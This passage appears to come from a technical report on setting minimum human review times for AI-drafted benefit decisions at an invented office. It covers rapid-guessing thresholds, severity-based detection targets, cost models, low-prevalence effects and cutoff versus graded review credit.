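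The minimum can be set as a fraction of the typical review time. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses 10% of the mean response time for each question, and the usual version of this rule also caps the threshold at 10 seconds. The office would need only a mean for each type of draft, and a mean of 60 seconds would give a threshold of 6 seconds. But the threshold falls when reviewers speed up. If a staff shortage halves the mean to 30 seconds, the threshold drops to 3 seconds and a four-second review becomes acceptable. A fraction of the coverage time would avoid this, since the coverage time does not depend on how busy the office is.

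**Finding where accuracy rises above chance.** The analyst takes all answers given within t seconds and calculates the share that are correct, CUMP(t), short for cumulative proportion. *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times* defines the threshold as

C = the largest t for which CUMP(t) ≤ g

where g is the share that people would get right by guessing, for example 25% with four options. The method uses evidence about whether answers are any good, which the other methods lack, so the office would need decisions on drafts whose correct answers it knows.

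The accuracy method fails when guesses are not random. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which rapid guessers preferred the middle options. They were right 33% of the time when the answer was B and 14% when it was D, compared with 25% by chance. In the paper's own simulations, the accuracy method produced a usable threshold in 75% of the cases with rapid guessing, but also in 13.6% of the cases without any.

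Wise (2019), in *An information-based approach to identifying rapid-guessing thresholds*, offers another criterion, which is roughly the time at which answers to a question start to correlate with people's results on the rest of the test. Applying it to office reviews would require many drafts with known errors for every reviewer, so it is probably impractical.

No time threshold cleanly separates rapid guesses from genuine answers. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods with measured reaction times and found that they misclassified between 8% and 16% of responses. In the harder simulations by Holopainen and colleagues, 10% of answers were rapid guesses, and even the best possible threshold misclassified more than half of them as genuine. One reason is that about a quarter of the simulated guesses took longer than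 a typical engaged answer. Holopainen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for test-takers, but it is quite plausible in an office, where somebody can open a draft, take a phone call and then approve it unread.

### Approving by default

A hurried reviewer usually approves the draft rather than choosing an option at random. In the earlier comparison of three reviewers, approving everything was more accurate overall than careful checking, so an analyst looking for the review time at which accuracy on all drafts begins to rise might not find one.

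The office therefore has to look at accuracy only on faulty drafts, where approving by default is never right. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes a similar adjustment, which sets the chance level at 0 for questions that people are unlikely to guess correctly.

A chance level of 0 causes a new problem, because a single success is enough to exceed it. If one reviewer rejects a faulty draft after 12 seconds, the formula gives a threshold of 12 seconds or less. The more reviews the office collects, the earlier the first lucky rejection is likely to be. A safer method is to compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate for reviews of the same length and require a clear gap. If reviewers reject 5% of sound drafts, they would have to reject about 11 out of 100 faulty ones for the office to be reasonably confident that they were doing better than guessing. After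 the correction for guessing, that is a detection rate of about 6%. The example curve reaches this rate after about 24 seconds, slightly later than the true onset.

The office also has to handle rapid approvals differently from rapid guesses. Welling and colleagues explain that analysts often code rapid guesses as missing answers, because a guess contains no information about ability. But a draft approved in three seconds still goes to a claimant. Suppose 200 of the day's 1,000 reviews are too fast and the other 800 have a detection rate of 77%. If the analyst drops the fast reviews, the model predicts 3.7 escaped errors. The 200 unchecked drafts contain another 4, so the total is 7.7, more than twice the prediction.

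Testing researchers also have different priorities from risk modelers. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation* prefers the 10% rule because it is unlikely to label real effort as guessing, even though it identifies only some of the disengaged answers. In a risk model, mistaking an empty review for a real one is usually the more dangerous error. Thresholds from testing can identify reviews that deserve no credit under any rule, but they are too lenient to show that the remaining reviews were long enough. How much longer a review should be depends on the detection rate needed, given the severity of the errors.

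### Adjusting for complexity

One coverage time will not suit every draft. The office can calculate it from features it knows in advance:

coverage time = reading time + pages to find × 10 s + figures to compare × 5 s

| Draft and reviewer | Coverage time |
|---|---|
| 240 words, four figures on four pages | 120 s |
| 480 words, four figures on four pages | 180 s |
| 240 words, eight figures on eight pages | 180 s |
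| 240 words, four figures on one page | 90 s |
| 240 words, four figures, each linked to its source | 80 s |
| 240 words, four figures on four pages, new reviewer | 162 s |

Word count alone is a poor guide, since doubling the number of separate lookups adds as much time as doubling the length. Checks that share a page take less time than checks on different pages, because the reviewer has to find the page only once. The task analysis should include time for any extra steps a check requires, such as looking up the benefit rate for a given income and household size.

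Links to the evidence save the time it takes to find the page, provided they lead to the record itself and not the AI's summary.

The new reviewer in the table reads 175 words a minute and needs 20 seconds per lookup. Experienced staff know where things are in the record, so a coverage time measured on the office's best reviewers will be too short for everyone else. Brysbaert also found lower reading speeds among older adults and people reading English as a second language. Longer words take more time to read, which is why people read non-fiction more slowly than fiction, which they read at 260 words a minute. Drafts full of legal terms may therefore take longer than other drafts with the same word count.

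The office can also use coverage time to provisionally adjust its detection curve. For a draft with a coverage time of 180 seconds instead of 120, it might increase the time constant in the same proportion, from 60 to 90 seconds, and leave the onset at 20. Detection after two minutes would then fall from 77% to 64%. The time constant may not scale with coverage time, so the office should test the longer drafts at two or three deadlines before relying on this figure.

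### When the item is too long to cover

Suppose the office starts using an AI agent to handle whole claims, and each claim leaves a 30,000-word transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. At 238 words a minute, reading the transcript takes about 126 minutes. If it contains one figure to check for every 60 words, as the original drafts did, the 500 lookups take another 125 minutes. A full review would then take about 251 minutes, so one person could not finish two in an eight-hour day.

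Education Progress gives 800 words a minute as the fastest reading speed researchers have measured, under favourable laboratory conditions. Even at that speed, the transcript would take 37 minutes without any lookups. The average of 238 words a minute may be too high for a transcript, since it comes from ordinary prose and a transcript may be full of code, file names and repeated output. It is also unclear whether people can keep up their speed for two hours. Tinker's students kept up 317 words a minute for half an hour, but on very easy paragraphs.

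A reviewer with ten minutes would read about 2,400 words, or 8% of the transcript. If an error is equally likely to be anywhere and is visible in only one place, the reviewer has at most an 8% chance of catching it, even with perfect attention. Ten minutes should therefore not count in the model as a review of the whole transcript, even though it would be generous for a 240-word draft.

The office could instead define a smaller item. Software might extract the 12 actions in which the agent changed a payment or a record, each with 150 words of context, and the reviewer would spend 30 seconds checking each action against the original documents. The coverage time for the 1,800 words and 12 checks would be just under 14 minutes. The reliability credit would then apply only to errors that a reviewer can recognise from those extracts. If the agent failed to open a document that would have changed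 the decision, all 12 extracts might look correct.

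## Setting the floor from the severity of the errors

Coverage time measures how long a reviewer at the invented benefits office needs to check everything in a draft once, but not whether one check is enough. A wrong payment date and a wrong payment amount may take equally long to look up, but the office can tolerate far more wrong dates than wrong amounts. To account for severity in the time floor, the office decides how many errors of each kind it can allow to reach claimants, works out what share of each kind reviewers must find, and converts that share into seconds of review.

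### From a tolerable error rate to a review time

The *required detection rate*, D*, is the share of errors that review must catch for the remaining risk to be tolerable:

D* = 1 − (tolerable escaped-error rate ÷ error rate before review)

If 2% of drafts contain an error and the office can tolerate 0.2%, reviewers may miss one error in ten, so D* is 0.9. If the tolerable rate is as high as the error rate, D* is zero and the office doesn't need to count review in the risk model.

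The time floor is the review time at which the detection function reaches D*. With the exponential curve from the deadline experiment, the steps are:

λ(1 − exp(−(t − δ)/τ)) = D*

exp(−(t − δ)/τ) = 1 − D*/λ

floor = δ − τ ln(1 − D*/λ)

The logarithm is negative, so the floor is longer than the onset time, δ. The floor grows without limit as D* approaches the ceiling, λ. If D* is at or above the ceiling, no amount of time would be enough, so there is no floor.

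Auditors of company accounts use a similar formula. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, includes a way to calculate how often a detailed test may miss a serious misstatement. The auditor divides the overall risk they are willing to accept by the probability that a misstatement arises and gets past every other check. If the acceptable risk is 5% and that probability is 50%, the test may miss 10% of misstatements, which corresponds to a D* of 0.9. The PCAOB cautions that the formula leaves out some factors. Its *AS 1101* gives the general rule that a higher risk of misstatement calls for a lower risk of failing to detect it.

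The formula must therefore use the error rate in the drafts that reach the office's reviewer. If software removed half of the errors first, that rate would be 1% and D* would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The office would also need a new detection curve for the remaining errors.

Other researchers start from a target but treat review as perfect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) fixes the share of errors that may escape, then looks for the smallest number of decisions to audit. It counts an error as escaped only if nobody audited the decision. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) has a formula for the error rate among AI answers released without review:

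error rate without review = error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) ÷ (1 − share of answers selected)

Suppose that software selects 200 of the office's 1,000 drafts for review, and that these contain 12 of the 20 errors. The other 800 contain 8 errors, a rate of 0.02 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1%. But if reviewers spend only 60 seconds on each selected draft, they will find 46% of the 12 errors and miss 6 or 7. An office that assumed reviewers catch every error in the selected drafts would expect 8 errors to escape, when the actual number would be between 14 and 15.

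*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the main US food-benefit programme, makes a similar assumption about time. Changing the time spent checking each AI warning from 5 minutes to 2.5 or 10 altered the cost of review but not which errors reviewers could correct. That is reasonable if 2.5 minutes is enough time to check a warning. On the benefits office's curve, however, halving a 197-second review would lower detection from 90% to 69% and triple the number of missed errors.

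### Three severity classes

The office's example curve has an onset of 20 seconds, a time constant of 60 seconds and a ceiling of 95%. Suppose the office divides errors into three classes and treats each separately, as if all 20 faulty drafts a day contained that kind of error.

| Severity | Invented example | Tolerable escape rate | Escapes tolerated | D* | Time floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
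| Minor | Payment date wrong by a day | 1% | 10 a day | 0.5 | 65 s |
| Serious | Wrong payment amount | 0.2% | 2 a day | 0.9 | 197 s |
| Severe | Payment wrongly stopped | 0.02% | 1 in 5 days | 0.99 | None is long enough |

For serious errors, the minimum review time is 20 − 60 × ln(1 − 0.9/0.95) = 20 + 60 × 2.94, or about 197 seconds. Whether to give a 190-second review no credit (a cutoff) or reduced credit (a discount) is a separate choice.

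At 197 seconds each, 1,000 drafts take about 55 reviewer-hours a day, or nine or ten people if each can review for six hours a day. The 65-second floor for minor errors takes 18 hours, or three people. So the office needs about three times the staff to let through a fifth as many errors. If it has only three reviewers and can't hire more, it can either release fewer drafts or accept more errors and claim less than 90% detection.

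The 65-second floor is shorter than the 120-second coverage time, so it probably doesn't satisfy the ICO's criterion that reviewers consider the relevant data. An office that also has to meet that criterion should use whichever time is longer.

Review alone can't keep severe errors within the office's limit of one a week, because even at the ceiling one a day would escape. A second reviewer might not help much. If the errors above the ceiling can't be seen on the office's screen, two people who each spend 197 seconds will together find 94.7% of errors, still below the 95% ceiling. A different kind of check, such as software that compares the four figures with the record, could do more. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the software would have to catch 90% of the rest to bring the total to 99%.

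The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is also cautious about claims this high. It says a typical assumption for a well-designed control system is that operators fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With monitoring and exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the failure rate may fall to one in 100, but HSE expects no better. The floor for serious errors therefore assumes typical operator performance, and severe errors would require the best that HSE expects. This comparison is generous to office reviewers, because the operators in HSE's figures often have an alarm to alert them.

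HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same threshold. If a plant claims that an alarm and an operator together reduce risk by more than a factor of ten, the two count as a safety instrumented system and must meet a more demanding standard. An office that needs a D* above 0.9 should likewise expect to provide much stronger evidence.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) names three other protections for when people can't inspect everything: a second checking channel, a delayed decision or a suspended service. For a wrongly stopped payment, delay may be the cheapest. The office could keep paying for two weeks after a draft recommends stopping, and ask the claimant to respond during that time. The paper also argues that a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) should state its objective if it relies on human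 intervention. For the office, this would mean writing down D* for each severity class.

### The review time that costs least

The office could assign a cost to each missed error and find the review time with the lowest total cost, instead of choosing a tolerable error rate. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) took this approach to factory inspection because ordinary work measurement made it difficult to choose a standard speed. It derived the working speed that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors.

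Lijo, an independent researcher, applied the same idea to AI drafts in October 2026. Some of his symbols have other meanings here:

| Symbol | Meaning here | Meaning in Lijo's paper |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Time constant | Share of working time that the AI saves |
| δ | Onset time | Increase in the rate of escaped errors with the AI |
| λ | Ceiling on detection | With a star, the cost per escaped error at which the AI stops being worthwhile |
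| κ | Not used | Average time to find an error, which is the time constant here |

In his model, a draft contains an error with probability q. The worker checks it for t minutes, and detection follows the exponential curve with no onset time and a ceiling of 100%. An error costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and a larger number, c, if it escapes. Someone else often pays that larger cost. The expected total is

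t + q × (D(t) × R + (1 − D(t)) × c)

Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save only a minute of later trouble. In the notation used here, that happens at

t = τ ln(q/q†), where q† = τ/(c − R)

The threshold error rate, q†, is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, workers need 5 minutes on average to find an error, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error costs 600. The threshold is therefore 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If the AI makes errors in 2% of drafts, the worker should check each one for 4.3 minutes. At 20%, the best checking time is 15.8 minutes. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold rise adds about 11.5 minutes, or 2.3 times the average time needed to find an error.

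In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, the worker lets errors through at the threshold rate, however accurate the AI is. Better software therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, until the software is good enough to use unchecked. If the AI's error rate drops from 20% to 2%, for example, the worker saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

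When there is no onset time and the ceiling is 100%, the office's formula for the time floor becomes τ ln(q ÷ tolerable rate), which is Lijo's formula with the tolerable rate in place of q†. The only remaining difference is that the office chooses the tolerable rate directly, whereas Lijo calculates q† from costs.

Every time floor therefore implies a value for the extra work that a missed error creates, compared with one that reviewers catch. On the office's curve, a floor minimizes the total work of reviewing cases and dealing with errors if this value is τ/(q(λ − D*)). For serious errors, this is 1/(0.02 × 0.05) = 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours of work. For minor errors, it is 111 minutes. An office that would spend 40 hours putting right each wrong payment should probably set a longer floor than 197 seconds. It can make this comparison even if it prefers to start from a target.

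Adding the onset time makes very short reviews a poor use of time, even when errors are severe, because a reviewer has to spend 20 seconds before finding anything. On the office's curve, reviewers find the most errors per hour at about 63 seconds a draft. If a review that long isn't worthwhile, no review is, so the best review time jumps from zero to 63 seconds as errors become more severe or more frequent. With each missed error counted as 1,000 minutes, the jump comes at an error rate of about 0.22%. Lijo's formula would put the threshold at 0.10%.

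*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also predicts that small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the worker between doing the task alone, using the AI and checking its output, and using the AI unchecked. Because the worker's interests can differ from the institution's, the choice that suits the worker may harm the institution. For example, a benefits reviewer with a quota saves time by skipping a check, but the claimant is harmed by any error it would have caught. The office therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to settle on the cheapest review time on their own.

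Overestimating the AI's reliability is also more harmful than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Once the extra errors that escape review are included, this worker loses 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks the AI is a tenth as reliable as it is loses only about 7 minutes.

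### Lijo's experiment and tests on people

Lijo tested parts of the model in his experiment on AI reviewers. The nine figures in each brief came from US regulatory filings made after the models' training data was collected. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A complete check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worth doing when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

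In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. It averaged 5 more lookups for each tenfold rise in the error rate, so average effort increased roughly as predicted. But in 96% of the reviews, the model made either no lookups or all nine. It made none in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, all nine in 54% of reviews at 5%, and all nine in every review at 10% or more. The average followed the logarithm of the error rate only because the share of complete checks rose.

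He then had the model review 40 drafts under different claims about the same drafter, whose true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave that rate, the model checked some figures in every draft and let no errors through. When they gave 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let through a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts. By the time values in the instructions, it saved about 21 minutes a draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified made hardly any difference.

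The experiment is good evidence that a false error rate can make this AI model check too little, since the model treated the same drafts differently. It provides little evidence about the logarithmic rule, because the prompt contained the costs and the model seems to have worked out whether a full check was worthwhile. The experiment also couldn't test whether the escape rate stays constant, because a complete check caught every error. Lijo fixed his analysis before the main run but didn't register it with an outside body, and he says the results are not direct evidence about people.

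Two older studies examined how people decide when to stop searching for defects. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, which was the best policy in the economic model. But when they were looking for a single type of fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people did a harder task that required them to search for possible defects and decide whether each one was real. They adjusted their decisions to the costs in some ways, but often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

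Complete scans make sense for a reviewer who checks an item in a fixed order. The chance of finding an error rises linearly with time, so if the first second of checking is worthwhile, every later second is equally worthwhile until the scan is complete. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* develops the cost model for this kind of search. An office whose reviewers follow a checklist should therefore compare complete checks with no checks, instead of expecting reviewers to gradually shorten each review as the software improves.

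An office that wants to stop checking must also show that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo's rule of thumb is that this takes about 3/q† audited drafts with no errors. For his example threshold, 352 drafts are enough for 95% confidence. For the benefits office's threshold of 0.22%, it would take about 1,400.

### When the harm has no agreed price

The cost method works reasonably well for a wrong payment amount. The office can estimate the staff time needed to correct it, add an amount for the claimant's trouble, and check whether the answer changes much under other assumptions. The claimant's share matters because if the office counted only an hour of its own work for each missed error, the lowest-cost review time on its curve would be zero, even with errors in 2% of drafts.

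Rare errors with very serious consequences are harder. Suppose that one draft in 100,000 would reveal a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. With 250,000 drafts a year, this would happen two or three times a year without review. If the office reviewed drafts only to prevent this, the cheapest review time would depend on the price of the harm as follows:

| Extra cost of missing the error | Cheapest review time |
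|---|---|
| 100,000 minutes (about 1,700 hours) | No review |
| 1,000,000 minutes (about 17,000 hours) | 155 s |
| 10,000,000 minutes (about 170,000 hours) | 293 s |

Reasonable people could defend any of these values, and some would refuse to choose one, on the grounds that staff time can't make up for a death. Lijo notes that nothing in his paper measures the harm from an escaped error. He also assumes that people are neutral about risk, which many safety regulators would not accept. Under that assumption, one disaster valued at a million minutes is no worse than 1,000 mistakes valued at 1,000 minutes each.

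The office can set a target for how often it will tolerate such a disclosure, rather than decide how many minutes of review it is worth spending to prevent one. If it tolerates one per million drafts, or one every four years, D* is 0.9 and the floor is 197 seconds. If it tolerates only one per ten million, D* is 0.99 and no review time is enough. Setting the target still involves a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, but managers, claimants and regulators can discuss one disclosure every four years more easily than a value in minutes.

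Both methods also need an estimate of the error rate, and the office can't measure a rate of one in 100,000 from ordinary samples. By Lijo's rule, the office would have to audit about 300,000 drafts without finding an error to show that the rate is no higher than that, which is more than a year's work. For errors like this, it would be safer to remove the opportunity for them than to debate the review time, for example by using software to keep protected addresses out of all drafts.

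The office can sensibly use costs for errors it can correct and targets for those it can't. If the cheapest review time varies from zero to several minutes across the prices people seriously propose, the calculation can't determine the review time, and the office should set a target openly.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The office's estimates will all be somewhat wrong, so it should find out which mistakes would change the floor most. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the tolerable escape rates fixed.

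| Assumption changed | Floor for minor errors | Floor for serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 197 s |
| Time constant 45 s instead of 60 s | 54 s | 153 s |
| Time constant 75 s | 76 s | 241 s |
| Ceiling 98% instead of 95% | 63 s | 170 s |
| Ceiling 92% | 67 s | 250 s |
| Ceiling 90% | 69 s | None is long enough |
| Error rate 1% instead of 2% | No review needed | 131 s |
| Error rate 4% | 114 s | None is long enough |
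| Onset time 40 s instead of 20 s | 85 s | 217 s |
| Two-step detection curve | 73 s | 160 s |
| Fixed-order detection curve | 83 s | 134 s |

For minor errors, the error rate matters most. At a rate of 1%, the office can tolerate every error without review, while a rate of 4% raises the floor by three-quarters. The ceiling on detection hardly matters, because the required 50% is far below it.

For serious errors, the ceiling matters most. Lowering it by one percentage point adds about 11 seconds to the floor at first, and much more as the ceiling approaches 90%. For minor errors, the same change adds less than a second. The time constant has a large but more predictable effect. Increasing it by 25% always lengthens the part of the floor after the onset by 25%, and never makes the target unreachable. The error rate can put the target out of reach, as the ceiling can, because at an error rate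 of 4%, D* is 0.95, which reviewers could reach only with unlimited time.

The ceiling is hard to measure precisely. If reviewers find 95 of 100 errors at the longest deadline, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The floor for serious errors could then be 170 seconds, or there might be no floor. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take about 460 faulty drafts at that deadline. An office with a high D* should therefore put most of its extra test reviews at the longest deadlines, while an office with a low D* should put them near the expected floor.

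The ceiling may also depend on the error rate. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Target prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

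Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect in a working hospital. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in normal work than in that session. This is stronger evidence for the office than the laboratory result, because it involved experts, real work and the same cases in both conditions. However, people in both the laboratory and the hospital were searching images, not comparing figures in a text.

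The office measured a ceiling of 95% with errors in half the drafts. If its real ceiling were 70%, the floor for minor errors would rise from 65 to 95 seconds, and no floor would work for serious ones. Some of the extra misses may happen because reviewers give up sooner when errors are rare. A time floor would help with those misses, but not with misses by reviewers who keep looking and no longer expect to find anything.

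This could also erase most of the time saved by better software. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% lowers D* for serious errors from 0.9 to 0.8, which should shorten the floor from 197 to 131 seconds. But if rarer errors made reviewers less alert and the ceiling fell to 85%, the floor would be 190 seconds.

### Drafts that can contain several kinds of error

The reviewer doesn't know in advance how severe a draft's errors will be, because the same draft could have a wrong date, a wrong amount or both. The office should calculate D* and a floor for each kind of error, using only the rate of that kind.

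Suppose 1.6% of drafts contain a minor error and another 0.4% contain a serious one, and the office tolerates missing half of the minor errors and a tenth of the serious ones. If the office pools them, the error rate is 2% and the tolerable rate is 0.84%, so D* is 0.58 and the floor is 77 seconds. At 77 seconds, reviewers would miss 42% of the serious errors, or 1.7 a day, but the office tolerates only 0.4. The pooled floor is too low for serious errors because most of the errors are minor and the office tolerates a larger share of those. Calculated separately, the floor is 65 seconds for minor errors and 197 seconds for serious ones.

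If reviewers look for both kinds of error at once, the office can use the longer floor, because every second counts towards both. A 100-second review would then get credit for minor errors but none for serious ones. But reviewers may not work this way. When Drury and Chi's ten subjects searched for two types of fault, six looked for both together and four looked for the easy fault first. Someone who finished looking for minor errors before starting on serious ones would need both search times plus the onset, or about 242 seconds. The office could avoid this by having the screen first show the figures that affect the payment amount.

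Reviewers may also give too much attention to the most common errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's frequency influenced people's searches more than the reward for finding it. Unequal rewards still helped people find the rare targets. Telling reviewers that a wrong amount matters much more than a wrong date might therefore improve detection, but the office shouldn't assume that this will fully offset the rarity of wrong amounts. It should measure the curve for serious errors in drafts that also contain the usual number of minor ones.

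The cost method handles mixed errors by adding up the expected time lost to each kind. Suppose a fifth of the faulty drafts contain serious errors, and missing a serious error takes an extra 5,000 minutes, compared with 100 for a minor one. Serious errors then account for 93% of the expected time lost. If both kinds of error follow the example curve, the total of review time and expected time lost is lowest at a review time of about 201 seconds, which is close to the floor for serious errors alone.

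The office may not need to apply the longest floor to every draft, because it can often tell from the type of decision how bad an error could be. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 drafts change a payment amount, and that the error rate is 2% in both groups. If those 100 drafts get 197 seconds each and the other 900 get 65, review takes about 22 hours a day instead of 55. The office has to sort the drafts using facts in the claim itself, such as whether the claimant reported a new income. If it sorts by the AI's draft, a draft that wrongly leaves a payment unchanged will go into the group with the shorter floor, where reviewers are most likely to miss the error.

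## Choosing between a sharp cutoff and a graded discount

The invented benefits office wants reviewers to find 90% of serious errors, which takes 197 seconds per draft on its detection curve. A 190-second review finds about 89%. If the office treats 197 seconds as a sharp cutoff, the 190-second review gets no reliability credit in the risk model, as if the reviewer had approved the draft unread. With a graded discount, it gets credit for finding 89% of serious errors. Nuclear safety analysts use both forms for different purposes, so the choice depends partly on how the office plans to use the number.

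### What speaks for each rule

A cutoff is easy to check because anyone with the log can count the reviews that lasted at least 197 seconds. Managers can also understand the rule without seeing a curve. With a cutoff that high, the office doesn't have to rely on the start of its curve, which is the part it knows least about. For a 30-second review, the exponential curve gives 15% detection and the two-step curve gives 4%. The office would have to choose between those figures under a graded rule, but with the cutoff the review gets no credit under either curve.

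The graded rule keeps information that the cutoff throws away, and colonoscopy shows how much that can be. According to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, leading professional societies recommend that doctors spend at least six minutes inspecting the lining of the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Detection improves gradually with time rather than jumping at six minutes. Each additional minute is associated with a 3.6% increase in the rate at which doctors find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), and studies have found further gains up to nine minutes.

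*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* puts the best single cutoff at about 7 to 8 minutes. In random pairs of one examination that found an adenoma and one that didn't, the one that found it had the longer withdrawal time in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% if time were irrelevant. Detection also kept rising with time in every age group. The doctors presumably set their own pace, so this doesn't prove that the extra minutes caused the extra detections, but it suggests that a single pass/fail cutoff is a crude measure of how thorough an examination was.

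### Three rules on the same 100 reviews

Suppose the office's log contains 100 reviews: 10 lasted 10 seconds, 30 lasted 60 seconds, 40 lasted 150 seconds and 20 lasted 240 seconds. The mean is 127 seconds. The first rule in the table gives each review the example curve's detection rate for its length. The second gives 90% to every review of at least 197 seconds and 0% to the rest. The third gives every review the curve's rate for the mean time.

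| Review time | Reviews | Credit by curve | Credit by cutoff | Credit by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| 60 s | 30 | 46% | 0% | 79% |
| 150 s | 40 | 84% | 0% | 79% |
| 240 s | 20 | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| All | 100 | 66% | 18% | 79% |

If the curve is right and errors are equally likely in all four groups, reviewers find 66% of the errors. On a day with 1,000 drafts, 20 errors and this mix of review times, about 7 errors would get past the reviewers, whereas the cutoff predicts 16 and the mean predicts 4.

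The cutoff errs on the safe side, but it can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a manager considers hiring someone so that the 60-second reviews can take 150 seconds. For 1,000 drafts, this would take 7.5 hours a day and catch about 2 more errors. The model with the cutoff would show no benefit, because 150 seconds is still below the floor.

The cutoff also depends on the curve, since the office used the curve to calculate the 197 seconds. If the time constant were 44 seconds instead of 60, the floor would be 150 seconds. The 40 reviews of that length would pass, and the total credit would triple from 18% to 54%. Under the graded rule, the same change would raise the credit from 66% to 72%. A cutoff is very sensitive to small errors in the floor when many reviews last about as long as the floor.

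### Why the mean time gives too much credit

The curve flattens as review time increases, so adding time to a long review catches fewer errors than adding the same amount to a short one. The mean review time doesn't reflect this, because it lets the extra seconds in the 240-second reviews make up for the seconds missing from the 10-second ones.

The 13-point overstatement in the table can be broken down by group. The 10-second reviews get 79% credit when they should get none, which adds 7.9 points to the total. The 60-second reviews get 79% instead of 46%, which adds 9.8 points. The longer reviews get less than they should, which subtracts only 4.7 points. Most of the credit for the rushed drafts therefore comes only from averaging.

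Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality: if a curve bends downwards, its value at the average is at least as high as the average of its values. An office whose software reports only the mean and standard deviation can estimate the size of the error:

overstatement ≈ ½ × (λ/τ²) × exp(−(mean − δ)/τ) × (standard deviation)²

The 100 reviews have a standard deviation of 74 seconds, so the formula gives a correction of about 12 points and a corrected detection rate of 67%, close to the true 66%. But the formula can also overcorrect badly. For the office that spends ten seconds on half its drafts and 110 on the other half, it lowers the rate from 46% to 29%, when the true figure is 37%. Using the individual times is much safer, and the office's software probably has them already.

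The error can also reverse near the onset time, where the curve bends upwards, so that using the mean review time gives too little credit. If half the reviews take 2 seconds and half take 30, the mean of 16 seconds is below the onset and earns no credit, although the 30-second reviews find enough errors for an overall detection rate of 7%.

Combining the mean with a cutoff is worse than using either alone. If the office applied a cutoff of 120 seconds, the coverage time, to the mean review time of 127 seconds, the whole batch would pass, including the ten drafts that somebody approved in ten seconds.

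### What people do when a time limit matters

So far we have treated review times as fixed, but people change their behaviour when credit depends on how many minutes they take. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. From 2004, emergency departments in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a target later lowered to 95%. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one.

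In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) analysed 24.7 million visits and found a very large spike in departures just before four hours. They had no data from before the target, so they estimated how departures would have been distributed without it. They counted visits in ten-minute groups, fitted a smooth curve to the groups outside a window from 180 to 400 minutes, and compared the curve with the actual numbers inside the window. They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes.

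Hospitals could have produced the spike by writing down false times. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded stay, because people who invent times tend to favour some digits, and judged that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. They also pointed out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in a year when missing it was expensive. If those hospitals had been willing to falsify records freely, they would have changed enough of them to meet the target.

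In England, much of the change was in what staff did, though not all of it was what the target intended. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been a way to meet the time limit, as these patients used hardly any resources on the wards. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, and Gruber and colleagues attribute this to the shorter waits. That estimate depends on the patients whom staff moved ahead of the limit being similar to those who stayed past it. The two groups looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could test.

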